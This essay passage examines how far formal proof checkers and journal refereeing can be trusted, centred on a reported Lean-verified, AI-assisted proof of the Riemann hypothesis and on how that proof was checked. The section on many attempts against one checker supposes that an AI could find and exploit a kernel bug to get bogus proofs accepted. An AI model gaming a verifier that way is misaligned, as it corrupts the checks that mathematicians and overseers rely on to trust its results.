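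The same formula applies to kernels. Two kernels that each accept one wrong proof in 10,000 would both accept only one in 100 million if their faults were independent, but one in 20,000 if half of the wrong proofs that get past one also get past the other. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) reports that the Lean Kernel Arena now has 36 checkers. But a mistake in the trusted statement would get past all of them.

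### Many attempts against one checker

A low failure rate is much less reassuring when a system can keep trying. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI works on 1,000 open conjectures and finds real proofs of 100. On each of the other 900 it makes 20,000 faulty attempts, and the kernel wrongly accepts one faulty attempt in 10,000. The chance that at least one attempt on a given conjecture gets through is

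1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 86 percent.

The kernel would therefore accept about 780 bogus proofs along with the 100 real ones, so only 11 percent of the accepted proofs would be correct. Requiring each proof to also pass a second kernel with independent faults would bring the proportion of correct proofs back up to 99.8 percent.

Real attempts are less random than this. Making 20,000 attempts is harmless if the kernel has no fault that the AI can reach, but if it has one, finding it once could be enough to "prove" all 900 conjectures. So far the danger seems mostly theoretical. Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to.

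Authors can also get a wrong proof published by submitting it to one journal after another. If each journal has a 70 percent chance of catching a wrong proof, an author who tries three journals has about a 66 percent chance of getting it published. If everyone with a wrong proof did this and ignored the reports, the share of published proofs that are correct would drop from 96.8 to 93.2 percent.

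### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 mathematicians accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before any journal had refereed it. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros are complex numbers with real part 1/2.

In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Maier (2026) notes that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and that almost all of them are wrong. If one claimed proof in 1,000 is right, a referee who catches 70 percent of wrong proofs would pass the right one along with about 300 wrong ones, so an accepted proof would have only a 0.3 percent chance of being correct. The chance would be about 9 percent with a referee who catches 99 percent of wrong proofs, and 91 percent with a kernel that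 misses one wrong proof in 10,000. A second independent kernel would remove nearly all the remaining doubt.

Levent Alpöge released his proof on 20 November as 175,187 Lean files, with no paper. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that an AI-written version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it unreadable. A referee reading a page an hour would need about 125 years of full-time work to finish it.

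The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. Their joint announcement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), explains that experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll's journal article on this part of the library, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), had appeared 16 months earlier, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. The statement excludes the point 1 because the zeta function has no finite value there and Lean has to assign it one by convention.

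Dozens of people also compiled the proof's files and got the same exported proof. Community members wrote a separate file containing only the statement, so that two tools could compare it with the theorem Alpöge had proved. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explained why the final theorems mean what they should, and scanned the files for anything that might introduce an unproved assumption.

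Some of the results needed interpretation. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that lean4lean ran out of its allowed steps on five files and accepted them once he raised the limit. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron did not check the proof because they didn't support one of its data types, but a newer version of con-leche accepted it.

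Nobody refereed the argument itself, and the checks were not fully independent of Claude, the AI that helped find it. Claude wrote con-leche, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code. I don't think this is a serious weakness, because nanoda and lean4lean also accepted the proof and the files are public. But the overlap means that these checks provide less evidence than the same number of fully independent ones would.

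De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described how mathematicians simplify, explain and extend a theorem. Here that work began only after the proof was accepted. Within five days Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, had posted a version about 220 times shorter, and six kernels accepted it. Rubinstein is writing a guide for human readers, with help from several AI models. His 265-page draft reduces the hypothesis to 13 others that it doesn't prove outright.

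On 29 November Axiom Math's *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026) extended the method to a family of larger number systems. Its Lean code assumes three results from the literature, so a reader who believes the theorem is trusting other mathematicians for those results and Lean's kernel for the rest of the proof.

The $1 million Clay prize for the Riemann hypothesis still depends on the older process. A winning proof must be published, withstand at least two years of public scrutiny and gain general acceptance, according to 虎嗅网's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026) ("Lean and Mathlib jointly confirm that Anthropic mathematician Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has passed formal verification").

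On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, posted Alessandro Masullo's draft proof of the generalized hypothesis, written without AI. Brian Conrad had studied the draft closely for months, and Vakil wrote that it was "so far looking good". Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the draft was 940 pages long and that, within about eight hours, several people had found problems in it using AI models.

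No journal had accepted the draft, so it would be unfair to count this as a failure of refereeing. Masullo knew the draft contained many errors and had planned to spend about another year revising it, according to 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026) ("A 12-year, all-human draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis comes out in a hurry: what will become of it in the age of AI?").

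Alpöge's proof shows that mathematicians will accept a theorem on a formal check alone. But the theorem was famous, its statement was short and already in Mathlib, and dozens of people volunteered to check the proof, all advantages that an ordinary paper lacks.

### What the trust rests on

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that proofs are special because they give mathematicians a reason for belief that doesn't depend on testimony, meaning other people's word that something is true. In principle, anyone can check the argument. De Toffoli and Duede also stress that mathematicians sometimes mistake a faulty argument for a proof, which is why they have developed social ways of catching errors.

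In practice, few people recheck published proofs. Geist and colleagues quote Hales on a 1,728-page proof by Almgren of a fundamental theorem in geometry. Hales asked whether the reputations of the author and editors were enough for him to cite it, and said he would feel very fortunate if he could work through the proof in a year.

Readers of a refereed paper usually don't know what kind of check it had. Of the 11 editors who answered this part of the questionnaire, six thought a referee should check every proof in detail and five thought checking some of the proofs was enough.

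Geist and colleagues also mention the Arrow–Debreu theorem, a famous result in mathematical economics. Cecil Phipps, the mathematician chosen to check it thoroughly, strongly objected to its publication. The editors accepted the paper anyway, relying on another referee's report of a few lines and comments from an associate editor who had decided not to check the mathematics thoroughly. Economists soon accepted the theorem.

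Trusting a refereed proof also means trusting the refereeing of the papers it cites, and of the papers those cite. If a theorem depends on 20 earlier results, each with a 96.8 percent chance of having a correct proof, the chance that all 20 proofs are correct is only about 52 percent. This figure exaggerates the danger, because most faulty proofs are of true theorems. But a formal proof with no assumptions beyond the standard axioms avoids the problem.

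Most people who believe Alpöge's proof also rely on testimony, from people like Sutherland, but they can check the proof themselves far more easily. Sutherland's page gives the commands, and the fastest check took under four minutes on a machine with 64 processor threads and about 50 GB of memory. Someone would probably expose a false report within a day, so even people who never run the commands have good reason to believe the reports.

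The check depends just as little on who wrote the proof. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), de Moura says he thinks mathematicians love Lean most for letting them work with people they have never met.

Rerunning a kernel doesn't give a reader the kind of reason that De Toffoli and Duede value, because it leaves the argument as obscure as before. Mathematicians may also have to wait longer for explanations. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) observes that authors have begun to use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they write it up clearly enough for others to understand.

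### A fair test

Researchers could compare the two kinds of checking directly, starting with a random sample of refereed papers from many fields and journals and a random sample of formal proofs, including ones written by AI.

Researchers would try to formalize every refereed paper in full. One team would write the formal statements before another team worked on the proofs, so that nobody could weaken a statement to make it provable. The second team would have to follow the published argument and record every departure from it, because AI-written formal proofs don't always follow the written argument. Torres reports that Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean proof OpenAI released with its Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof.

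The researchers would also have to decide whether to assume cited results or prove them too. If they assume them, they measure only the errors in the paper itself, whereas proving them measures how far a reader can trust everything the theorem depends on. Both figures would be useful, but they shouldn't be combined.

For the formal proofs, experts would compare each statement with the theorem its author announced and read the definitions that statement depends on. Several up-to-date kernels that share little code would then recheck the proofs.

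A separate panel would grade all the errors without knowing the authors, the journals or which sample each error came from. The panel would need to distinguish a misprint from a false theorem, and a repairable gap from a proof that needs a new idea. The researchers could also plant known errors in some of the material to estimate how many the auditors miss. They would have to publish every case where the formalizers got stuck.

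The samples would have to be fairly large. If 3 percent of refereed proofs and 1 percent of formal ones had serious errors, the researchers would need about 770 proofs of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

Even then, authors who submit formal proofs may differ from those who submit ordinary papers. To compare the checks themselves, the researchers could send the same new manuscripts to journal referees and to a formalization team, and keep each group's findings from the other until both had finished.
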